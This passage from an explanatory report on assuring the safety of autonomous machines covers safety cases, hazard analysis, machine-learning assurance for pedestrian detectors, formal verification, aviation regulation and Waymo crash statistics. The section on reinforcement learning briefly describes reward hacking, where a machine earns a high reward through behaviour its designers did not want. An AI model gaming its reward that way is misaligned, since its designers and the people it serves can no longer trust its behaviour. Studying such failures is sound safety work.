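The developer then stages 300 encounters in the corridor, and the robot touches nobody. By the rule of three, the chance of contact could still be as high as 1 in 100 per encounter. If the robot meets 200 people a day, that rate would mean two contacts a day. The trials are too few to support the sub-claim on their own. The developer also needs reliability data for the scanner and brakes, and evidence about how badly a low-speed contact would hurt a frail patient.

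A reviewer can also challenge the assumption. If a freshly mopped floor halves the braking force, the robot and the walking person together cover 4.06 metres before the robot stops, but the scanner detects people only within 3 metres. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. The developer could answer this one by limiting the robot to 0.6 metres per second during cleaning, which reduces the distance to 2.34 metres, but would have to show that the robot can determine when someone has mopped the floor.

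### Finding the hazards

The argument for the hospital robot holds only if the developer has found the significant hazards. Engineers have two long-established methods for finding hazards caused by broken parts.

A fault tree starts from the harmful event and works down to its causes. The robot could hit a person because the scanner misses them, the computer sends no stop command or the brakes fail. Any of these is enough, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate. The brakes fail only if both the main brake and the emergency brake fail, so those two go under an AND gate. Suppose the main brake fails once in 10,000 stops and the emergency brake once in 1,000. If they fail independently, they will fail together once in 10 million stops. But if a single relay operates both brakes and fails once in 100,000 stops, the robot will lose its brakes about 100 times as often. Drawing the tree is a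 good way to find such a common cause.

Failure modes and effects analysis works upwards from the parts. The analyst lists the ways each part can fail and traces the effect on the whole robot. For example, a wheel sensor that reads too low would let the robot drive too fast, and braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The British safety regulator, HSE (2025), proposes adapting both methods to industrial AI, together with two from the process industries, HAZOP and layer of protection analysis. In HAZOP, a team asks what would happen if, say, a flow were too high, too low or reversed. Layer of protection analysis estimates how much each safeguard reduces the risk.

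A machine can also do harm when nothing has broken. Nancy Leveson of MIT, who ran the 27-programmer experiment with John Knight, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for this problem. It treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts first decide which losses and hazards matter, then draw the control structure, which shows the commands and feedback that pass between people and machine components. They then work out how each command could be unsafe and what could cause that. Analysts check for four standard ways a command can be unsafe, shown here for the hospital robot's stop command.

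| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | A patient steps out of a doorway and the robot keeps going |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | The robot stops in front of a lift as staff rush a patient to surgery |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order | The robot brakes when the patient is already closer than its stopping distance |
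| The controller ends it too soon or too late | The robot moves off while the patient is still in front of it |

The last example could happen when a patient with a walking frame pauses in front of the robot and it stops. Its software treats anything that has stood still for ten seconds as furniture, so it plans a route round her. She thinks the robot is waiting for her and steps forward just as it sets off. The scanner, software and brakes have all worked as designed, but the software misclassified the patient and she misunderstood what the robot was doing.

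Analysts turn this into a safety constraint, for instance that the robot must not start moving while anything that could be a person is within 1.5 metres. This keeps the robot still for longer and makes it more likely to block the lift, so the developer might add a handle that lets staff push it aside. Both the constraint and the handle need their own claims and evidence in the safety case.

Fault trees and STPA work better together than separately. A fault tree could include the patient with the walking frame only if someone had already thought of her, whereas STPA prompts the analyst to ask what happens when a stop ends too soon. But STPA produces no failure rates, and its results still depend on the analysts' imagination and knowledge of the hospital.

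### What the frameworks require

ISO 21448, the road vehicle standard for safety of the intended functionality, covers harm that occurs without a fault. In its terms, the pausing patient is a triggering condition and the ten-second rule is a functional insufficiency. It requires developers to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and to search for others that nobody has identified.

The standard also distinguishes an acceptance criterion from a validation target, as *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains. An acceptance criterion represents the absence of unreasonable risk, and a validation target is a value that developers use to argue that they have met the criterion. For example, a hospital might accept the robot if it injures people no more often than porters with trolleys do. The validation target could then be a number of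 hours that the robot operates in the corridor without injuring anyone.

UL 4600 covers the whole safety case. The current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision. It sets goals and lets developers choose how to meet them. Philip Koopman, who helped write the standard, gave the example of avoiding pedestrians in a webinar summarised in UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023). A developer might meet that goal by having the vehicle steer round them and stop when that is impossible. Since its first edition, the standard has required a log of hazards but allowed any reasonable method of finding them. It also includes long lists of topics to consider. According to the scope statement in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*,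 meeting the requirements may not be sufficient, and developers should add to the lists.

York's SACE, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, fits the hospital robot better because it covers autonomous systems in general. It has eight stages:

1. Define the operating context.
2. Identify the hazardous scenarios.
3. Write a "safe operating concept", which sets the limits on the machine's behaviour.
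4. Derive safety requirements from it.
5. Show that the design meets them.
6. Manage failures that could cause harm.
7. Deal with operation outside the intended conditions.
8. Verify the result.

Each stage comes with a reusable pattern for its part of the argument, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram of claims that branch down to evidence. At certain points, the developer must also make a second argument about confidence. For example, the developer must show both that the robot handles every hazard on the list and that the list is good enough.

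SACE stops at deployment and covers one machine at a time, so a hospital with ten robots would need further work on how they affect each other. Mulvana (2024) notes that SACE also assumes ordinary safety engineering is going on alongside it. Mulvana's paper, *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE*, applies the guidance to a proposed AI-controlled glovebox for nuclear material.

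*Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts* (Hawkins and McDermid, May 2026) applies a wider framework, BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded), to factory vehicles and humanoid robots. Balanced means weighing safety together with other ethical concerns, such as whether the workers who bear a risk also benefit from it. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), integrated means connecting the social, ethical and technical reasoning so that a reader can trace it, and grounded means following established safety practice, including effort in proportion to the risk. The University of York built BIG by combining SACE with an ethics framework and AMLAS, the university's guidance for learned components. SACE leaves the ethical argument for what counts as "sufficiently safe" to others, while BIG includes it in the same safety case, where a reviewer can challenge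 it.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published more about its method than most developers have, though its two main papers leave out the safety case and the numerical targets for a release. The 2023 paper divides hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards, such as a blind spot between sensors, come from the platform. Behavioural hazards come from the way the car drives, and operational hazards come from running the service.

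*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each candidate release, meaning a particular combination of software, vehicle and intended use.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether analysts have found the causes of hazards and reduced those above the risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how bad the result would be |
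| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its requirements, and the risk from any it fails |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car handles conflicts that others start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
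| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law, in tests and in driving |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations that could cause serious injuries, and how well the tests cover them |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each reported bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve risks above "very low" on time |
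| Field safety | Whether monitoring of the service finds new risks and staff act on them |

No single criterion decides the outcome. Waymo sets targets before each review, and the 2023 paper states that missing them delays approval. But the 2025 paper describes the final judgement as a qualitative weighing of all twelve criteria, with no formal order of priority. A single event can still block a release, and the paper reports that this has happened. It justifies the weighing by arguing, correctly, that nobody can yet combine risks from such different sources into one number. But this also means that an outsider can't tell how far a good collision forecast might make up for a weak result on, say, stranded cars.

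The owner of each method writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which has already approved the targets, then approves the release. It also decides in which conditions and cities the release will be used, how quickly it will be rolled out across the fleet, and for how many miles. A release might therefore be approved for clear weather but not for dense fog.

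The safety case, unlike the release review, is an argument that the review method itself is sound and that applying it consistently will keep the risk acceptable. For each criterion, its authors must argue that the criterion is reasonable and that the method gives credible evidence of meeting it. For collision avoidance testing, they must justify comparing the car with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver and show that the simulated conflicts are realistic and varied enough for a meaningful comparison. Favarò and colleagues admit that a driving system can be good or bad regardless of how well the argument is made.

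### The objection from Nimrod

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely reached a hot air pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, should have identified that danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), found that the people who produced the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had handed over its part of the work with more than 40% of the hazards still open.

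Leveson argues that this is to be expected, because people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and give less weight to evidence that it isn't. She would have them try to show that it is unsafe. According to Favarò and colleagues, she also criticises diagrams such as those in Goal Structuring Notation, because their tidy trees of separate claims can encourage the same bias. Honest people can have this bias too. The developer of the hospital robot could run 300 careful trials with standing dummies and never ask what happens when a patient is lying on the floor.

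Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. Others have responded to the objection with independent review, defeaters and updates to the case during operation.

Reviews of a safety case differ in how independent the reviewer is and what the review covers. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* confirms that UL 4600 requires an independent assessor but allows that person to work for the company being assessed. Under the first edition, the assessor mainly checked that the case was complete and traceable. The second edition also has the assessor examine its technical substance, according to *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)*. At Waymo, the people who write the safety case are separate from the staff who develop and run the methods, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Waymo (2025)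 also reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD examined policies and interviewed staff to audit how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case, and found that Waymo's approach follows an industry best practice and an ISO standard. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows its own process, but it doesn't establish that the cars are safe. The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which supported the sign-off.

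Recording defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, makes the search for flaws part of the safety case. Some defeaters show that a claim is false, as a collision in the corridor would. Others show only that the evidence doesn't support the claim, as when all the dummies were standing. Waymo adds columns for limitations and counter-arguments to its table of arguments, which improves on a list of supporting evidence. But the counter-argument column records alternatives to Waymo's approach and the reasons for rejecting them, so every entry supports Waymo's approach. An approver would learn more from a list of unanswered defeaters, with an estimate of the risk each one leaves.

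The third reply is to keep the case open to revision after deployment. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI systems depend on another company's model, which may change outside the system owner's control, so a case that was sound one month may no longer describe the system the next. Waymo's field safety staff watch for new risks and can suspend all or part of the service.

Waymo's freeway service shows how hard it is to update a safety case in practice. Before the recalls of November 2026, Waymo had recalled its cars because some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports. The pauses and recalls show that Waymo responded to evidence against its cars' safety, but the first correction did not remove the hazard. To support a claim that it had, Waymo would have needed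 evidence from many different layouts of cones, signs and closed ramps, including ones unlike those in the original incidents.

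## What changes when the machine has learned its behaviour from data?

The hospital robot in the previous section stops because of a rule that an engineer can read: if the scanner detects anything within 2.36 metres, the program sends a stop command. A reviewer can trace the safety requirement to that line of code, and the line to its tests. Standards for conventional software, such as DO-178C for aircraft, rely on this traceability for every requirement.

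Suppose the developer gives the robot a camera and a neural network so that it can distinguish a patient from a linen trolley. The requirement is now "detect pedestrians", and no line of code implements it. The code only multiplies and adds, and it would be the same in a network that detected cats. The two networks would differ in their weights, the several million numbers that training adjusts until the outputs match the examples. Nobody can identify which of those weights the network uses to recognise wheelchairs.

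Code coverage, a standard check on testing, also fails for neural networks. For ordinary software, testers measure how much of the code their tests have run, because code that never ran may hide a fault. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron in a network to some degree, so a single test image can give 100% coverage.

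### One pedestrian detector, from scope to deployment

Developers cannot trace each requirement to specific code in a trained network. York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) instead relies on evidence about how they made and tested the network. It divides the work into six stages: safety scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces its own part of the safety case, and a problem in a late stage can send developers back to an earlier one.

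*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) takes an emergency braking system called SMIRK through all six. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar reports an object the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network decides from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian, and if so the car brakes.

In the scoping stage, engineers work out how the network could contribute to harm. SMIRK's network, for example, could miss a pedestrian or make the car brake hard for no reason. The engineers then list safety requirements for the network. When they apply the rest of AMLAS, they assume these requirements are correct. If the radar fails to report a pedestrian, the network has nothing to classify, so the car may not brake even if the network's safety case has no flaws.

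Developers then turn these requirements into numbers they can measure. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) does this for a car approaching a crossing at 60 kilometres an hour. The network has to detect pedestrians from 50 metres away. At the paper's figure for comfortable braking, a loss of 20 kilometres an hour each second, the car needs 25 metres to stop. That leaves the other 25 metres, or a second and a half, to recognise the person and decide. The network may miss a person in no more than one frame in five, and must place them within 50 centimetres of their true position.

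SMIRK's limits are similar, including a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres. That rate is almost harmless if misses are independent from frame to frame, because the chance of five in a row is less than two in a million, but it is lethal if 7% of pedestrians go undetected in every frame. Borg and colleagues therefore also required that at most 3% of five-frame windows contain two or more misses, though a network could meet that limit and still miss 3% of pedestrians completely.

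At the data stage, developers have to show that their images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Gauerhof and colleagues checked a public collection of street videos against requirements for a car in Britain. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe and showed no pelican crossings, a common British type with traffic lights. They also contained no fog, umbrellas, running pedestrians or people with disabilities, and most pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres.

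Labels can be wrong too. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal scans in which a model's errors fell by 30% when specialists resolved their disagreements by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

AMLAS also calls for three separate sets of data: one for development, one for the developers' own tests, and one that the developers never see. SMIRK's third set has 208,884 images, but they show only three simulated people, plus some cubes and pyramids. Consecutive frames of the same figure are nearly identical, so we can't count each image as a separate trial when applying the rule of three.

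Training produces a log of design decisions and the results of the developers' own tests. One important decision is the confidence threshold at which the network reports a pedestrian. A lower threshold catches more people but causes more needless braking. Borg and colleagues chose a threshold that gave false detections in 0.1% of their development images. In their own tests the rate was 0.42%, about four times that limit. Cylinders were the only objects other than pedestrians in the development images, and the network mistook cones and spheres for people.

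In the verification stage, an independent team tests the network on images the developers have not seen. For SMIRK, engineers from another company did this and found that the system met every limit once it included a detector for unfamiliar objects. Results averaged over all images can hide a dangerous weakness, so testers also examine particular groups of images. In the developers' tests, 778 of 139,526 images showed a person partly outside the frame, as when someone steps into the road close to the car. The network missed 169 of these people (22%), compared with 22 people in all the other images combined.

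Gauerhof and colleagues found a similar pattern with distance. Their network missed about 7% of clearly visible people who appeared 200 to 400 pixels tall, but 47% of those who appeared 50 to 75 pixels tall. It was an experimental network from 2020, so these rates don't describe today's cars.

When developers deploy a network in a machine, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls for them to list their assumptions about the hardware, software and inputs, and then check each one. For example, a car's computer may need a smaller version of the network that stores its weights less precisely, and developers have to test that version too.

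The whole system also has to work. SMIRK's developers identified 2,430 combinations of conditions for a pedestrian in the car's path, such as the person's speed, position and direction, and tested 25 of them. Every pair of conditions appears in at least one test, but the tests could miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions combine.

Monitoring continues after deployment because the original analysis may have missed a hazard. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the tissue. Its developers had not foreseen this error and had to revise their hazard analysis.

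### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training favours those that earn a reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) introduces AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of AMLAS for this method. There is no fixed set of labelled examples, because the machine's own actions determine which situations it meets. The data stage therefore produces plans for training, internal testing and independent verification. A single action is also hard to label as safe or unsafe, so the requirements apply to whole sequences of behaviour.

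One example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. In 1,000 internal trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time, averaged 16 steps in unsafe zones, and had collisions in 7.6% of missions. The developers counted this as a pass, but the results are weak evidence that the vehicle met the first two requirements. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would reach the goal at least this often in about one of every 12 sets of 1,000 trials, and an average of 16 steps can include many missions with more than 20.

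The verification team also ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed two of its three requirements. The lower success rate could be due to chance, but the extra time in unsafe zones probably isn't.

Testers also have to look for reward hacking, where the machine earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers did not want. A vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous with some loads.

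### What a mathematical proof can cover

Tests sample a network's behaviour, whereas formal verification can prove a statement about every input in a given range. The best-known example involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its original version looked up advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and outputs one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

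A neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero if it is not. In an invented network with one neuron, the sum is 2x − 6, where x is the closing speed in metres per second, and the output is a braking score. An engineer wants to prove the score is at least 4 at every speed from 5 to 10. Over that range, 2x − 6 rises from 4 to 14, so the claim holds at every speed in the range, including those nobody has tested. If the range included speeds on both sides of 3, where the neuron switches on, the proof would have to handle the speeds above and below 3 separately. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. The verification program has to rule out most of these without examining them one by one.

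Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues did this in *Reluplex* (2017). They proved for 42 of the networks that no input produces "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, and approaching fast. Their program also found an input for which one network gave the wrong advice. After a "weak left" advisory, with the aircraft well separated in height, the network should have advised "weak left" again or "clear of conflict", but it advised neither.

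These proofs cover the network's calculation but not the sensors that supply its inputs. If the drone measures the distance wrongly, the network may give advice that fits the measured distance rather than the actual one.

Network size is a further limit. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take very long in the worst case. On another property, their program ran out of time for four of the 45 networks. Later tools are much faster, and by 2022 their annual competition included an image classifier with 138 million weights. But the tools only had to prove that small changes to particular images would not alter the result, which is far less than proving a rule for all images.

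Practice in 2025 still reflected this limit. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis of neural networks among the emerging methods that regulators and industry are exploring. Imrie and colleagues used a formal method on their delivery vehicle, but only on a simplified model with four variables, estimated from 5,000 trials, so the result depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

The main obstacle to verifying a pedestrian detector is stating what to prove, and faster computers and better algorithms would not remove it. A condition such as "another aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead" is a range of numbers, but nobody can write down the range of pixel values that contain a person. If someone could, the neural network would be largely unnecessary.

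Researchers therefore usually prove something weaker, called local robustness. They take one image that the network classifies correctly and prove that the answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues give 0.06 as an example of such a limit and note that a user can learn little from such a proof about how the network will perform in rain.

The proof doesn't even cover the same person moving slightly. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a pedestrian's dark trousers are 0.1 against a road at 0.6. If the pedestrian moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along the edge of the trousers change by 0.5, about eight times the limit. The proof also applies only to a person the network has already recognised, so it provides no evidence about anyone else. A network that answered "no pedestrian" to every image would be perfectly robust, because its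 answer would never change.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

If developers can't prove that a network will work on every input, they can try to detect the inputs it wasn't prepared for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes several ways an input can cause problems, using the example of a European car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside that domain but may hardly appear in the training data. The network may also fail to learn a sign that the data do contain.

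SMIRK uses a common type of detector called an autoencoder, a second neural network that compresses each image by about 97% and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder learned only from the training images, it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared error of the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and does not brake for it.

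| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame windows with two or more misses | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The autoencoder rejected every cube and pyramid, which brought false detections below the limit. It also rejected many images of people, so the share of missed pedestrians rose about 18-fold. SMIRK still passed because that share had been far below the 7% limit. SMIRK keeps ignoring any object it has rejected, so a wrong rejection in one frame can make a person undetectable for the rest of the encounter.

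Much of the danger comes from how SMIRK responds to an anomaly. It ignores unfamiliar objects, which prevents needless braking, but such an object may be a person in unusual clothes. A robotaxi could slow down instead, which is usually safer, but then each false alarm slows it needlessly. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of familiar ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. With a camera that takes 30 frames a second, it would raise about three false alarms every two seconds. Developers can reduce these by requiring several alarms in a row, but then the car reacts later.

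SMIRK's results also come from an easy test, since cubes and pyramids look nothing like people. Even so, Borg and colleagues switched the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres because its results there were so unreliable. Hodge and colleagues describe a comparison of 20 detection algorithms in which errors in the training labels clearly reduced performance. Many of the algorithms could not distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network had misclassified. A detector of this kind is useful as one safeguard among several, but a safety case can't assume that it will catch whatever the training data left out. (A later section covers monitors that check a machine's actions instead of its inputs.)

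### What regulators accept

For cars, the main document on learned components is ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles. Paterson and colleagues list it among the guidance that AMLAS has supported. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the specification's safety lifecycle to a learned object detector to build an assurance argument, much as Borg and colleagues did with AMLAS.

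Aviation regulators are more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. EASA (2026) describes Level 0 as AI that processes information without any link to decisions, and Level 1 as AI that assists a person. Level 2 AI takes decisions or actions under human oversight, and Level 3 AI may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

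Aviation also grades software by the worst effect of a failure, from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept learned components only at levels C to E, and only if they are trained before deployment on labelled examples.

Within those limits, EASA requires learning assurance. Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft systems as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance turns this into a W by adding a second V, which runs from the network's requirements through data and training to verification of the trained model. Developers then put the model on the aircraft's computer, show that it still behaves as it did after training, and test the complete system.

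EASA also wants a numerical bound on how much worse the network might perform on new data. Such bounds normally assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the old, so they do not cover out-of-distribution inputs.

Two recent EASA proposals extend this approach. NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA intends them to apply first to the areas of aviation that the Act names, and possibly to others later. Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper (EASA, 2026), released in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, including operations with nobody present. The consultation on the Concept Paper proposal closed in August.

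In the United States, the FAA has started with individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function needs only a low assurance level, level D. Collins supplied evidence about the network's design, training data and test results. Although the network was only part of a larger system, the FAA did not relax its requirements. The FAA will begin with "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, rather than "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use.

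Both regulators have helped write a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a plan to publish in June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

The FAA is mainly concerned that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished network. It wants applicants to measure properties such as the expected error and how far the output changes when an input changes slightly. SMIRK suggests that an approver needs both kinds of evidence. The developers could find out how often the network missed people at the edge of the image only by testing it after training, but an approver would need the record of how they made the data to learn that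 208,884 images contain three people.

The draft goes no higher than level C, which excludes any function whose failure would be likely to kill someone. An equivalent limit for roads would rule out relying on a learned pedestrian detector in a driverless car. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The first issue also leaves out reinforcement learning, but EUROCAE plans to publish a gap analysis on it in June 2027.

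## How do the failures of autonomous machines compare with human error?

SMIRK's network classified cones and spheres as people, an error a human driver would rarely make. Human drivers make other errors, so to judge a machine's errors, an approver needs to know which human errors the machine prevents and which new ones it introduces.

### How people fail

The psychologist James Reason distinguished slips, lapses, mistakes and violations, and HSE describes each. In a slip, someone does something they didn't intend. In a lapse, they forget a step. In a mistake, they do what they intended, but it is the wrong thing to do. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually to get a job done faster rather than to cause harm. A driver who hits the accelerator instead of the brake has made a slip, and one who pulls out because an approaching car seemed further away has made a mistake. Speeding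 is a violation.

In *Errors and violations on the roads*, Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990) asked 520 drivers how often they committed various errors and violations. The answers fell into three separate groups: violations, dangerous errors and fairly harmless lapses. Older drivers reported fewer violations than younger ones, but no fewer errors. *Elderly drivers and their accidents* cites later studies of drivers of all ages, in which those who reported more violations also had more crashes, but those who reported more errors or lapses did not. All of these studies rely on self-reports, and drivers can't report errors they didn't notice.

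If violations do cause a large share of crashes, automation has an obvious advantage because it doesn't involve drunk driving, texting at the wheel or speeding to get to work on time. Most of the machine failures in the earlier sections resemble mistakes, because the software carried out its calculation correctly but the result was wrong for the situation. HSE notes that people tend to make mistakes when a task is new or unexpected, and often fall back on a rule that worked in a similar situation. Much the same happens when a learned component receives an out-of-distribution input.

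### What the 94% figure measured

Advocates of self-driving cars have often said that human error causes 94% of crashes. The number comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), which summarises a survey of 5,470 American crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators visited the scenes and normally recorded one "critical reason" for each crash, which was often the last failure in a chain of events. They assigned that reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%, and the reason was unknown in the rest.

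Among the drivers, 41% had failed to notice something in time, often because they were distracted. Another 33% had made a bad decision, such as driving too fast for the conditions, and 11% had controlled the car badly. A further 7% had failed to act at all, mostly because they were asleep.

Suppose a driver glances at a phone while a parked van hides a pedestrian crossing, and hits someone who steps out. The investigators would probably have recorded inattention as the critical reason. A parking ban or a lower speed limit might also have prevented the crash, but the 94% figure doesn't account for such measures. NHTSA warned readers not to interpret the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as assigning fault. The investigators also inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they could easily have missed an internal fault.

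Streetsblog's *The 94% Solution* (2020) criticises organisations for continuing to cite human error as the cause of crashes despite the warning. Studies that measured other things have produced similar percentages. Stanford CIS (2013) lists a 1980 British study that put the figure at 95% but included errors by pedestrians, and a 2001 American study in which drivers' behaviour "caused or contributed to" 99% of crashes.

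Even with a perfect count of driver errors, we could not tell how many crashes automation would prevent, because a machine in the driver's place might make the same error, or avoid it and make a different one. To estimate the effect, we would also have to specify how the machine will drive.

IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) estimated how many of more than 5,000 crashes from the same survey self-driving vehicles would prevent. It assumed that every vehicle was self-driving, detected hazards reliably and had no driver who could be drunk or asleep, but otherwise took the same risks as people. Such vehicles would prevent about a third of the crashes: the 23% that came only from errors of perception and the 10% that involved an incapacitated driver. The other two-thirds involved errors such as misjudging a gap, driving too fast or steering badly in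 an emergency.

Detecting a hazard is only the first step in avoiding it. IIHS cites the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The software had trouble identifying her at first, then failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car, and then failed to take the right evasive action.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, an industry group, objected to the study's assumption that self-driving cars would take the same risks as human drivers. According to Fudzilla's *Self-driving cars will only stop a third of US crashes*, the group calculated from the study's data that 72% of crashes were avoidable if the cars also obeyed speed limits and other traffic laws. For the same crashes, one can therefore estimate that 94%, 72% or 33% were avoidable, depending on what one assumes about the cars.

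Results since then have been closer to the industry group's figure. IIHS itself found in 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. The earlier arithmetic can still be right, because Waymo's cars seem not to take the risks that the forecast assumed. Waymo designs them to keep to the speed limit. The two numbers also measure different things. The forecast covered crashes serious enough for someone to call an ambulance, on roads with no human drivers left, whereas Waymo's cars share the road with human drivers, who sometimes hit them.

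### Crash rates and their corrections

Companies must report driverless-car crashes to NHTSA, and until June 2025 the rules covered any contact, including a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police, so a direct comparison of the two records would make almost any robotaxi look dangerous.

In *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the 68% figure, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this by reading the reports. They started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed those that happened on private property, had a person driving or weren't really crashes, which left 736. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes"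 or "maybe" for only 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no driver.

They then divided by mileage and compared the result with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
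| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |
| All | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. We can conclude almost nothing from the Austin result, because it is based on two crashes. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% below the human rate. By the Poisson method, two crashes over that distance are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

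The study's main weakness is that it relied on short, often partly redacted accounts to judge each crash. But it counted every uncertain case against Waymo and did not adjust for crashes that human drivers never reported to the police. Both choices make Waymo look worse, so 68% is probably an underestimate for those cities and years.

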